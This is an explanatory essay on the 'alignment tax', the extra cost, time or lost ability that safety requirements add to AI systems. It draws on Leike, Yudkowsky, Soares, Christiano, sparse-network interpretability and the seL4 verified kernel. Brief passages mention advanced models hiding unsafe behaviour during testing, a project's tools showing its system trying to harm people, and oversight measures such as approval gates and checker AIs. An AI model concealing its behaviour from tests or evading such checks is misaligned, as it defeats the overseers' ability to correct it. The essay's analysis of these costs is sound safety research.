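# Whether Safety Requirements Make AI Systems Harder to Build

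## What it means for safety to add difficulty

Safety overhead is the extra money, labour, computing power or calendar time a system needs, or the ability it loses, because it must be safe. The comparison is with a stated baseline, a system that somebody builds, or could build, without the safety requirement. Writers on artificial intelligence usually call this overhead the "alignment tax" or "safety tax", alignment being the work of getting an AI system to act as people want it to. Its size matters because a large overhead gives a developer and its competitors a reason to build the unsafe version.

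### The two specifications

A specification states what a system has to do. For a warehouse robot, "do X" might mean carrying a box from one shelf to another, and "do X and nothing harmful" would then mean carrying the box without ever hitting anyone on the way. Every robot that meets the second specification also meets the first, so the second cannot be easier to meet. Logic alone does not determine the size of the difference in difficulty, which could be enormous or zero.

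The two specifications also call for different evidence. One good run shows that the robot can carry a box, but even a thousand don't show that it will never hit anyone, because that claim covers every worker, obstacle and future trip. In *Structured programming* (1969), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra similarly argued that testing ordinary software can reveal bugs but cannot show that there are none, because there are far too many possible inputs to test them all.

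Dijkstra was writing about correctness, not harm. "Do X" is also a claim about every situation if the customer wants X every time, but customers seldom insist on that. A translation program that garbles one sentence in a thousand is still a good one. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) identifies two differences between mainstream AI research and safety research. Mainstream research demonstrates what a system can do and optimises its average performance, while safety research has to show what nobody can make the system do and bound the worst case. On this view, the 0.1% of cases that a system failed are more informative than its score of 99.9%. Navaie adds that no finite set of tests can establish the safety of a general-purpose system, and that an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour while under test.

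The difficulty depends partly on whether the safety requirement is strict or relaxed. A strict requirement allows no violation of the safety limit, while a relaxed one allows a small, stated amount, so engineers can use statistics to check whether a system meets it. To be 95% confident that the robot hits someone on fewer than one trip in 1,000, an engineer needs about 3,000 test trips in a row without hitting anyone, and those trips have to resemble the later ones. Aviation regulators aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a figure Navaie offers as an analogy, not as a target for AI. By the same arithmetic, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years of flying for a single aircraft.

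So engineers who face severe requirements have to argue from how the system is built, and the work this takes varies greatly with the design. Dijkstra calculated that if a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, the whole program works with probability at most p^N, which is about 37% for a hundred components at 99% each. He also considered a program with N two-way branches in a row, which has 2^N routes through it. Checking a claim about the program by following each route separately takes N × 2^N steps of reasoning. An engineer who first works out the net effect of each branch, and then reasons only about those effects, can check the same claim in 3N steps. For twenty branches, that is 60 steps instead of about 21 million.

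AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as editing files or buying things, have prompted a more detailed version of the second specification. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) divides it into competence (the agent accomplishes what the user intended), restraint (it stays within the authority the user granted) and resistance (it rejects control by an adversary). An agent that deletes the right file and then three others it had no permission to delete has competence without restraint. The usual tests record only whether a system refused or complied, and according to the paper they miss restraint altogether. They also make it easy to forget that safety alone takes almost no work to achieve, since an agent that refuses every request harms nobody. The difficulty comes from requiring an agent to be both safe and competent.

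### How developers train language models

Many recent measurements of safety overhead concern language models, which are programs that learn from examples how to produce text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers make them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text by training on an immense collection of it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model". Fine-tuning is later, smaller training that changes how the base model behaves.

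One way to fine-tune a model is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different behaviours and those that earn higher scores become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a model that predicts which answers people prefer. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer. They compare the resulting systems using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that benchmark scores often overstate how useful a system is in practice. A fall in a benchmark score is therefore also limited evidence of what is lost by making a system safer.

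### Three kinds of overhead

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* sorts the burdens of alignment into three kinds.

Performance overhead is the ability a model loses because of a safety requirement, or the extra computation needed to recover it. If the original model scores higher on a task than the safer model, the difference is the loss. The loss may not show up on a benchmark. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses, and Leike counts this as performance overhead. Rival generators with fewer safeguards spread more widely, although he notes that the products also differed in other ways.

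Development overhead is the extra labour, data, computation and money that developers spend during building. For a language model, it includes researchers' time and payment to the people who rate answers. Leike roughly guessed that the total for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, was 5 to 20% of the cost of developing its underlying model. The third kind, delay, is the extra calendar time before anyone can use the system. Delay can fall while development overhead rises. For example, a company that hires twice as many raters may finish sooner but pay more.

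*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes a similar division. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or run, and date-competitive if it arrives no later, or not much later. Kokotajlo counts running costs under cost, whereas Leike can express them as lost performance. More importantly, Kokotajlo compares a system with its competitors, while Leike compares it with its own unaligned version. A laboratory's safety overhead therefore does not by itself determine whether it leads or lags its rivals.

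The kind of added difficulty that hurts a project most depends on the competition it faces. Kokotajlo imagines a race in which the first system past some threshold improves itself so quickly that its owner wins outright. A project that finishes 100 days later loses that race, even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. If AI instead spreads through the economy over decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, and price and performance determine which project succeeds. Leike thinks that even a 10% performance overhead might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch suppliers. He is far less worried about performance overhead in AI systems that do alignment research, because those systems don't have to win customers.

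### Turning lost performance into computation

A three-point drop on a benchmark is hard to compare with the cost of computer time. Leike therefore proposes measuring the drop by how much more computation the safer model needs, while answering, to regain the original score. If it needs T% more, the overhead is T%.

Suppose a model normally writes one answer to each question. If the safer model always has to write two, from which the developer keeps the better one, it uses twice the computation, an overhead of 100%. In Leike's second example, a model needs four answers on 10% of tasks and one on the rest. It writes an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 answers per task, an overhead of 30%. Leike's post gives the overhead as 40% because it multiplies four by 10%, which counts all four answers as extra, including the one the baseline would have written anyway. The same method would give 200%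 for the first example. In general, writing n answers on a fraction f of tasks adds an overhead of f × (n − 1).

Under this conversion, losses of very different sizes can have the same overhead. If a safer model gets each question right half the time, independently on each attempt, and a perfect checker recognises a right answer, a second attempt raises its success rate from 50% to 75%. Under the same conditions, a model that starts at 90% reaches 99%. Both models need twice as many attempts, so the overhead is 100% whether the gain is 25 points or nine. More attempts can't recover some losses, such as when the safer model refuses a certain kind of question every time. Somebody also has to pick the better answer, so counting attempts understates the overhead where checking is as hard as answering.

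### The choice of baseline

Every figure for safety overhead is a comparison, and people who disagree about the figure have often compared with different things.

One possible baseline is the cheapest system that runs at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses something close to it in *aligning adds time*, where he compares a careful project with one that cuts every possible corner. He expects the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. Another baseline is the cheapest system that a customer would use. Suppose the cheapest warehouse robot that can move boxes costs $100,000 to develop, the cheapest one a warehouse would buy costs $150,000, and the safe one costs $165,000. The safe robot costs 65% more than the first and 10% more than the second. The $50,000 difference between the first two paid for reliability that the buyer would have demanded even if nobody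 had mentioned safety.

For language models, researchers mostly use a third baseline, the same model before safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes this as a subtraction:

overhead = (score of the pretrained model) − (score of the safety-trained model)

with both scores taken on the same set of general tests. The attraction is that the two models share their weaknesses. A model may answer badly in a language because its safety training did damage there, or because it never learned the language well. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares each safety-trained model with its untrained counterpart for this reason, so that only the damage counts as a cost of safety.

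This baseline is incomplete too. It misses safety work that developers do before the comparison begins, and *Who Pays More for Safety?* expressly excludes the filtering of harmful data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests adding synthetic text to the pretraining data. The overhead of this method can be measured only against a second model pretrained without the added text. The paper reports a marginal effect on general ability, and it also counts the complexity of implementing a method as overhead.

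A base model is also an awkward product, because it is trained to continue text rather than to help users. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. A purely commercial developer would therefore have done some of the training that people call "alignment" anyway, and comparing against the base model attributes the benefit of that training to safety.

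### Negative overhead

Overhead is negative when safety work makes the system better or cheaper than the baseline. *The case for a negative alignment tax* takes RLHF as its main example. RLHF made models' answers less toxic and the models much more useful. The leading laboratories all adopted it, probably because they could not compete without it.

Most of the objections readers raised to that essay concern its baseline. One commenter proposed comparing the RLHF model with a model whose raters reward only helpfulness and ignore harm. The commenter argued that the second model would probably be at least as capable and would not refuse requests, so training for harmlessness does add overhead. Another pointed out that if a laboratory knows a cheaper way to gain the same ability, spending on alignment still costs it something. A third distinguished how much alignment work reduces a system's usefulness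 on average from how much harder a safe advanced AI is to build than the nearest dangerous one. The first can be negative while the second is positive. The essay's defenders replied that some techniques inherently improve both safety and ability, and that a developer who finds one has a better choice of systems than before.

Both sides can be right, because overhead depends on which system is the baseline. Every system that does X harmlessly also does X, so overhead can't be negative against the easiest possible system to build that does X. It can be negative against the system a developer actually built, because developers don't know the easiest design, and a search for safer ones may turn up improvements they had missed. A negative figure is good news for that developer, but a competitor might be able to take the same improvement, drop the safety requirement and build the system even more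 easily.

A positive figure also doesn't mean that the spending made the system safer. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* argues that safety training can make a model less safe. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes from mixed evidence on language models that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together, without assuming that one must fall when the other rises.

### Once, at a constant rate, or compounding

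A single figure for one system also doesn't show how the overhead accumulates over a series of systems. Suppose that ten development steps would each take one unit of effort without safety requirements, and that these requirements add 10%. If developers do the safety work only at the first step and reuse it later, the total is 10.1 units. If they have to repeat it at every step, the total is 11. If the overhead compounds from step to step, the first step takes 1.1 units, the second 1.21, and the tenth about 2.6, for a total of roughly 17.5.

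An alignment method that worked for every future system would be a one-time overhead, however expensive the research behind it. A filter that checks each answer before the user sees it uses about the same share of computation for as long as the system runs. Overheads compound only if the handicap at one step carries into the next. The obvious way for this to happen is for a safer but slower system to do the work of building its successor, and Leike allows that performance overheads could build up across generations of AI in this way.

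## Two hypothetical projects, one careful and one not

Eliezer Yudkowsky compared a careful project with one that cuts corners, and tried to put a number on the delay before anyone had built either system. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to align very capable AI. Both hypothetical projects are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn and reason about roughly as many subjects as people can. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that aligning such a system takes extra code and testing, and rules out doing everything the fastest way.

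### The proposition

Yudkowsky's page on the explanatory website Arbital describes two ways of developing AGI. In one, a responsible project creates an aligned advanced AI, hurrying where it can but taking enough care to keep its probability of success above 25%. In the other, a project takes every possible shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence, a system that far surpasses human abilities. Both projects have access to the same ideas about making AI more capable, and to similar computing power. Yudkowsky claims that the careful project ordinarily needs at least 50% more serial time than the careless one, or two more years, whichever is less. Serial time is the time a series of steps takes when each has to wait for the one before.

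If the careless project takes T years, the careful one takes at least

T + min(0.5 × T, 2) years.

If a project would take two years done carelessly, it would therefore take three done carefully, and a ten-year project would take twelve. The 50% rule applies when the careless project takes less than four years, and the two-year rule applies when it takes longer. Care adds only 20% to a ten-year project and 10% to a twenty-year one, so the claim is more modest than the 50% figure makes it sound.

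The 25% requirement is lenient. A project with almost a 75% chance of failing still counts as careful, and one that required 95% confidence would presumably take longer.

The two projects also end with different products. The corner-cutting project's system is powerful but doesn't do what people want. In the warehouse, the equivalent baseline would be a robot that moves fast but doesn't deliver boxes. The gap therefore includes the work of making an AI pursue the intended task at all, so it should be larger than the overhead measured against a working product. It measures the lead a careful project needs if the other project's system would be a disaster for everyone.

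Yudkowsky was writing for readers who already accepted the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of almost any intelligence can have almost any goal. If the thesis is true, making a system smarter doesn't make its goals good, so somebody has to do that separately. A reader who rejects it could reasonably expect the extra time to be close to zero.

### Other kinds of engineering

The argument begins with projects outside AI, where, to Yudkowsky's knowledge, a strong demand for any one of several properties normally adds at least 50% to development time. These properties include safety, reliable behaviour in new conditions that nobody can test in advance, and avoidance of even a single catastrophic failure. An aligned AGI would need several of them at once, and according to a comment on Arbital, a project manager would be extraordinarily lucky to get even two while adding less than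 50% to development time.

Yudkowsky's examples vary widely. Engineers check a space probe at length because they can't correct it after launch. Surgeons take longer to operate on people than they would on equally complex plants if killing 10% of the plants were acceptable. NASA has paid 100 times the usual price per line for some almost bug-free code. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, keep their code small and approve every part of it. Yudkowsky guesses that this adds far more than 50% to the time each function takes.

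These comparisons support the direction of his claim better than its size. He gives no measured times, and NASA's figure is for money. Some comparisons, such as a nuclear power station against a coal one, change the product as well as the safety requirement. He also says most of the cost of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding, but a customer with no interest in safety would pay most of that cost too, because a rocket that explodes doesn't deliver its satellite.

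Yudkowsky also argues from the record of bad forecasts. AI researchers once gave computer vision to two undergraduates as a summer project. In an experiment he recalls, students gave the same completion dates for the best case as for the average case, then finished slightly later than their worst-case dates. He suspects that people who expect alignment to take only 10% longer are making the same mistake. But the careless project will overrun too. If a two-year careless project and a three-year careful one both take twice as long as planned, the careful one still takes 50% longer, although the gap grows from one year to two. Overruns raise that percentage only if safety work overruns by a larger proportion than the rest.

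### The costs Yudkowsky expects

The second part lists what a careful AGI project would spend time on. Some items are extra components, such as a second AI, trained on different data, that checks the first for problems. Others are forms of inspection. Before the programmers let the system carry out a plan, they question it about what it expects to happen and stop to look at its reasoning while it answers. The whole team also has to examine each new optimisation method before anyone uses it.

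Human approval slows the work in a different way. If a person has to approve every major action, the project can move no faster than that person. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote later in 2017, describes such a rule. The system measures how much it has improved and suspends itself after a set amount, until a programmer has validated the gain. The rule protects the project even if the improvement takes a millisecond, because nobody has to react in time to press a button. However, a step that could have taken a millisecond now takes as long as the programmer does.

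The careful project also refuses shortcuts. It lets the AI optimise only small and relatively safe pieces of itself, so programmers do by hand what the other project leaves to its AI. It doesn't rent Amazon's computers, because it doesn't trust another company with the code. When something surprising happens, the team stops and looks for the cause, whereas a less careful team would keep trying patches until the system ran again.

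Yudkowsky thinks a project needs many such precautions because it can't tell in advance which part will fail. His example is the O-rings, the seals that failed on the Space Shuttle. Engineers who don't know that the seals are the weak point have to strengthen everything. He doesn't insist on his own list, since he expects that anyone with a concrete plan for alignment would have a different one that also included demanding precautions.

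In July 2017 Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, wrote a list of ways such work could stop a leading project, which he later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. It concerns an imaginary group that could have a self-improving system within a year if it were reckless. The group wants an alarm that goes off when the system thinks about certain subjects, but the programmers can't read its thoughts well enough to build one. When they forbid it to think about ways of deceiving people, it loses the ability to ask them clarifying questions. Each problem forces them to redesign or retrain large parts of the system, which can take many months. Soares compares this to adding a feature to Twitter, which is far harder than adding it to a simple copy that someone wrote in an afternoon.

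He later called the list narrow and warned readers not to treat it as representative. He wrote that the real problem would probably come earlier. A team might learn from its tools that its system is trying to kill everyone, and have no idea how to change that. The careful project would then be unable to finish, rather than just months late.

### What a readable network costs

Both lists are predictions by people who already expected alignment to be hard. Researchers have since measured a drawback of one of the items, transparency. Yudkowsky argued that a careful project can't use an enormous neural network in any part of the system that it needs to trust, because nobody would understand what the network was doing. A neural network passes signals between many simple units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. In an ordinary "dense" network, almost every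 weight is nonzero, so each unit influences many others and people struggle to trace how the network reaches an answer.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models at OpenAI on code while forcing most of the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its performance at a fixed level. The part that remained was, on average, about 16 times smaller than the part left from a dense model that predicted code equally well. In one sparse model, the mechanism for choosing the quotation mark had just 12 parts and nine connections.

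The researchers could use what they learned to predict failures. One model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. A very long list should dilute that signal, and when they tried one, the model closed the list wrongly. Very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

Sparse models are easier to read, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. People also have to do the reading, which took a researcher roughly a day for each of the three mechanisms that Gao and colleagues studied by hand. Gao and colleagues see considerable room for better training methods, but they think sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones or to match the most capable systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research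 into how networks work internally, reports that this kind of training still needs substantially more computation and that researchers struggle to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

These figures are far above 50%, but they measure computation, not calendar time, and they apply to a model that is readable throughout. Yudkowsky asked for transparency at the points a project has to trust. Even if those points are a small part of a system, making them readable could double the computation needed to run it. Suppose they account for 1% of the system's computation. If they come to need 100 times as much, the whole system needs 99% more, and if they need 1,000 times as much, it needs 999% more.

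A developer might avoid much of this by keeping the dense model and using a sparse one only to inspect it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with links that translate signals between the two. When they altered one readable signal in the sparse model and passed the change across, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. They suggest building sparse models for narrow but important subjects, such as deception. Users would then run the dense model, which needs less compute, and only the developer would spend the extra compute on the sparse one. The results are preliminary and come from very small models.

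### Whether the careful project could be faster

MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* continues the earlier fictional dialogue between Amber, who has invested in a company that makes drones for buying and selling goods, and Coral, a computer security professional who argues for Yudkowsky's position. Coral gives the same threshold, 50% or two years, for any new kind of system that must be secure, and calls it "a very, very optimistic lower bound". Amber asks whether good security practices might make a project's work so much cleaner that it beats its insecure competitors to market.

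Coral replies that if everyone has the same tools, insights and resources, a competitor can take any fast and careful method and make it faster by leaving out the care. Suppose the fastest careful method takes 30 months, including two weeks of checks that serve only safety. A rival who skips the checks finishes in 29 and a half months. So a careful project can't be faster than the fastest possible project, but the argument doesn't show how much longer it has to take. In this example, it takes less than 2% longer.

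An example from the first dialogue shows how small the overhead can be. Amber wants to protect a file of passwords by encrypting it and hiding the key elsewhere on the computer. Coral would store only a "hash" of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can use to check a password but can't turn back into one. Coral's design has fewer parts and is safer, because there is no key to steal. A careless programmer who stores the passwords unscrambled saves very little work. Coral would add that few people think of such designs unaided. If so, much of the overhead is in finding or hiring those who do.

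To show how large the overhead is, Coral compares OpenBSD with Ubuntu, a popular general-purpose operating system. OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what Ubuntu does, a limitation its developers accept because they couldn't review that much code. The comparison therefore shows a loss of ability and doesn't give a figure for delay.

Leaving out the checks also saves no time if the software then crashes in front of customers and the rival has to put them back. Coral answers that ordinary testing removes the bugs customers would notice and leaves the rare ones. In the first dialogue, MIRI calculates how rare these can be. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 10^2,400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, a computer that receives a billion random inputs a second won't receive one of them before the end of the universe. But an attacker who understands the program may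 find one on purpose. The rival can therefore sell a product that works for every honest customer and is still insecure.

The overhead of safety, compared with building a usable product, therefore depends on how failures happen. If they often happen by chance, customers will insist on a fix anyway, so safety adds little work. But almost all the work of preventing failures is extra when they happen only if someone searches for them. Yudkowsky puts advanced AI in this second group, even without a human attacker, because a powerful system searches through a huge number of possible actions and may find harmful ones its designers never imagined. Someone who expects AI systems to fail in common and visible ways would expect a smaller overhead.

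### Why more staff might not help

A rich project could hire more people to do the safety work, which is why the proposition is about serial time rather than labour. Soares illustrates the difference with invented numbers. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can divide 900 of them into five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish that part in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. Four people could work on these in parallel, but adding more people would not speed them up, so this 10% of the labour determines how long the whole project takes.

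Soares uses the example to criticise the common argument that work making AI more capable is justified because it also helps alignment. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. A discovery that brings AGI two years closer leaves 24 years, which is too few even if the discovery also completes all 900 years of the divisible research at once.

People who disagree with Soares mostly dispute how much of the research is serial. He thinks that many people can share the work of observing how existing systems behave, while new theoretical concepts take time that extra staff can't shorten. He argues that scientific fields have often had to raise a new generation of researchers on a flawed framework before anyone could replace it. Others reply that once AI is close to human ability, far more talented people will work on alignment, with a real system to study. That would help a great deal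 if most of the research is observation, but very little if most of it is theory. The numbers in the example are hypothetical, so they aren't evidence for either view.

*Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team* concludes in its introduction that a safety-conscious group would need a lead of more than a year over its rivals. Yudkowsky's formula gives a similar answer, since a one-year lead is enough only if the careless project takes two years or less.

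### Reducing the overhead or getting it paid

In an introduction to the subject, markovial and Dakara describe the two extremes of this overhead, called the alignment tax. With no tax, nobody has a reason to use an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, aligning a system removes all its usefulness, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. Between these extremes, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, distinguishes two approaches. One is to get companies and governments to accept the overhead, for instance by holding a system back until it is aligned. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing the kinds of AI that are easier to align or by finding ways to align the kinds that developers already use.

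Christiano set a demanding goal for the second approach in February 2017, about two weeks before Yudkowsky posted his proposition. Ideally, aligning a system would take no extra resources. More precisely, he would count a method as a success if the share of resources spent on alignment falls towards zero as systems become more powerful. Suppose the resources needed for alignment grow with the square root of a project's budget. If a project with a budget of 100 units spends 10 on alignment, or 10%, a project with 10,000 units spends 100, or 1%.

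He gave two reasons for setting such a high standard. First, researchers can usually tell whether a method forces developers to give up some technique, but they can't easily tell how large a disadvantage that will be later, and they are likely to underestimate it. Second, a developer who alone adopts a method with a large disadvantage may be overtaken by a less careful one, so such a method works only if companies and countries agree to use it. That agreement becomes harder to reach as the disadvantage grows. One drawback of the standard is that researchers may be unable to tell whether meeting it is impossible or merely difficult, and they could spend years trying while ordinary systems were already reliable enough in practice.

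Christiano was describing a goal, and Yudkowsky was predicting what would happen by default, so both could be right. But Christiano has also made predictions. In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, he expected alignment to receive 5 to 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour expected 1 to 5%. Christiano also expected concern about the risks to delay AI by three to six months if they looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario that ends badly.

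By Yudkowsky's formula, a three-month delay is enough only if the careless project takes six months or less, and a six-month delay is enough only if it takes a year or less. A one-year delay is enough for a careless project of up to two years, and a two-year delay is enough for a project of any length. Christiano's upper figure therefore just reaches Yudkowsky's minimum.

Yudkowsky became more pessimistic. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he says that the main obstacle is technical, and that even if a handful of projects or governments cooperated, they couldn't stop somebody else from building a fatal AGI "3 months or 2 years later". In *AGI Ruin*, he says he would accept a powerful AGI that carries out one decisive engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, without proof of safety or perfect values. But he thinks existing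 techniques are not on course to avoid even an AI that is almost certain to kill everyone. He has said that a textbook from the future might contain a simple solution that works, but that people won't find it in time. On this view, a careful project might be only slightly slower than a careless one if it had the textbook, but no realistic amount of extra time would be enough without the textbook.

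In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two goals that this debate often merges, solving alignment and achieving "fully competitive safety", which means being able to keep up with extremely incautious developers. By his definition, people could solve alignment and still be much slower than a project that ignored it. He also thinks people should consider giving up some of the benefits of superintelligent AI for safety, or getting the benefits without building superintelligent agents.

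### Expectations of a small or negative overhead

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, by contrast, argues that a large overhead looks increasingly unlikely. It mentions a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing AI's abilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. The survey measured opinions, and a researcher could give that answer while believing that safe systems take twice as long to build.

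A reader replying to *The case for a negative alignment tax* described an AI agent that reviews each action before taking it. The designers can have it predict whether the action will work, what it will cost and whether it is ethical. Because all these predictions use the same machinery, adding the ethical one takes almost no extra design work. It does slow each action slightly, so the reader called the overhead small but positive. The stripping-down argument leads to the same conclusion, since a rival could copy the agent and remove the ethical check. Such an agent wouldn't meet Yudkowsky's 50% threshold unless making the ethical predictions reliable turned out to be the slow part.

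*Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, an essay by researchers at the software company AE Studio, is more optimistic. It claims that alignment techniques can enhance an AI's abilities, and compares them to the design of the F-16 fighter. The reformers behind the F-16 wanted a light aircraft, an idea that military leaders at first dismissed as naive. The comparison is a reasonable answer to the view that constraints always make a product worse. But the reformers wanted a light aircraft because they thought it would fight better. A safety requirement helps in the same way only when it demands a property that users already want.

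## An operating-system kernel proved correct

Yudkowsky compared AI with other kinds of engineering without giving measured times, but the team that built seL4 recorded both the effort of writing it and the effort of proving it correct. seL4 is an operating-system kernel from the Australian research institute NICTA and the University of New South Wales. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can damage anything else on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, so it contains only the functions that need this control and leaves the rest, such as device drivers, to ordinary programs. It has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language.

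The team completed the main proof in July 2009. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) gives the fullest account of the work and its cost.

### What the team proved

The team's article *seL4* uses a short piece of code to illustrate Dijkstra's point that tests can't rule out bugs. The code divides the smaller of two numbers by the larger. Two tests are enough to run every line, and both pass, but the code fails whenever the larger number is zero. A proof covers every possible input, including any the tests missed.

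The team proved functional correctness, which means that the C code can do only what its specification allows. They worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each operation does. For example, when the kernel chooses which program to run next, this specification permits any program that is ready. The executable specification adds how the kernel performs each operation, in this case by searching lists of programs in order of priority. The team generated the executable specification from a Haskell prototype, then wrote the third description, the C code, by hand to make it fast.

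The team connected the descriptions by proving "refinement". A detailed description refines a simpler one if every step the detailed one can take has a matching step in the simpler one that ends in a matching state. Because each step matches, any sequence of steps does too. The team proved that the C code refines the executable specification and that the executable specification refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

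People wrote the proofs, and a program called Isabelle/HOL checked every logical step. Much of the work went into invariants, which are statements that must stay true whatever the kernel does, such as "every link in this list points to the right place". An invariant is laborious to prove because the team has to show that no function in the kernel breaks it. Invariants accounted for 80% of the effort of connecting the two specifications.

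If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes and always finishes what a program asks it to do. The team later proved that one program can't change or read another's data without permission. This took 4.1 person-years, compared with 20.5 for proving functional correctness. They proved these security properties for the short abstract specification, and refinement then carried most of the results down to the code.

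### What the proof assumes

The original proof assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, worked correctly. The team later removed this assumption by checking the compiled program against the C code, which took about two more person-years. They still assume that the hardware, the start-up code and the handwritten assembly are correct.

The mathematical model also leaves out time, so the proof doesn't rule out a program learning a secret by measuring how long operations take. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes continuing work on such leaks. That work depends on new guarantees about the hardware. Heiser (2026), one of the kernel's developers, therefore calls seL4 bug-free "in a strong sense (subject to assumptions)".

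No proof can show that the team specified the right system. If the specification allowed something harmful, correct code could do it too. The security proofs reduce this risk, but only for the kinds of harm that somebody thought to define.

### Ten times the effort, or twice

Klein and colleagues put designing and writing the kernel at 2.2 person-years. The correctness proof took another 20.5, including nine for tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, for a total of 22.7. Trustworthy Systems, the group that maintains the proof, gives a total of about 25 person-years on its *Proof Statistics* page. Klein explains in *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* that the 25 includes exploratory work and models that the team later abandoned. Klein and colleagues estimate that a new kernel built and proved by the same methods would take eight person-years, six of them for the proof.

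They offer two baselines besides the 2.2 person-years. SLOCCount, a program that estimates labour from the number of lines, gives four for a kernel of this size without any proof. Pistachio, an earlier kernel of the same family, took its developers about six. Different combinations of these figures produce very different ratios:

| Work counted (person-years) | Baseline (person-years) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
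| Kernel and proof, 22.7 | Writing seL4, 2.2 | 10.3 |
| Kernel and proof, 22.7 | SLOCCount estimate, 4 | 5.7 |
| Kernel and proof without the reusable tools, 13.7 | Pistachio, 6 | 2.3 |
| Estimated repeat, 8 | SLOCCount estimate, 4 | 2.0 |
| Estimated repeat, 8 | Pistachio, 6 | 1.3 |

The "ten times" that people quote is the figure in the top row. The "two to three times" comes from Heiser's blog post *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), which uses Pistachio as the baseline and leaves out the tools. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, give "a factor of five" over good ordinary engineering. Toby Murray (2015), another member of the team, guessed that a claim of 25 times came from comparing the 25 person-years with the single year that somebody might need for a very basic kernel. He recommended the 2014 paper as the authority.

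Ten times is too high an estimate of the work that proof adds to a usable product, because the kernel that took 2.2 person-years still had bugs. Testing and early use exposed 16 in the C code, and the proof exposed 144 more, many of them serious enough to crash the kernel or let an attacker in. A commercial developer would have had to pay to find some of these anyway. But two to three times is too low for a team that has to invent its tools, as this one did. The bottom two rows apply to a mature field, and they rest on the team's own estimate of the work a repeat would take.

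The 2.2 person-years are also well below both other baselines. Klein and colleagues credit the Haskell prototype, which they recommend even to projects that don't plan a proof. If they are right, part of the work done for safety saved more effort than it took. The evidence is thin, though, because one baseline comes from a formula and the other is a single kernel built by a different team.

None of these ratios measures delay, so they can't be compared directly with Yudkowsky's 50%, which refers to serial time. The design and proof overlapped, and together they took a little over four years, from April 2005 to July 2009.

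### Cost per line

The usual way to show that software is highly trustworthy is certification. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security, certification at the second-highest level costs about $1,000 per line of code by an industry rule of thumb. Klein and colleagues calculate that seL4 cost $362 per line, including the tools, and that doing it again would cost $127. By these figures, proof costs less than certification, even though certification requires less, since its highest level doesn't demand a formal link between the design and the code.

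In an earlier paper, Klein called the comparison "not entirely fair" because certification mostly concerns security, not functional correctness, and includes work other than verification. That paper gives $700 per line for the whole project. If both papers count the same lines, most of the difference from $362 comes from the price of labour, since the $700 figure is based on a person-year costing about 1.8 times as much.

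In *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014) estimate that repeating the seL4 project would cost around $200 per line, which they call comparable to the cost of similar low-assurance software. Their white paper came from NICTA and the defence company General Dynamics, which planned to sell products based on seL4. However, at the paper's labour price, SLOCCount's estimate of four person-years comes to about $64 per line, so a verified kernel at $200 would cost about three times as much.

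### Flight software and the NASA claim

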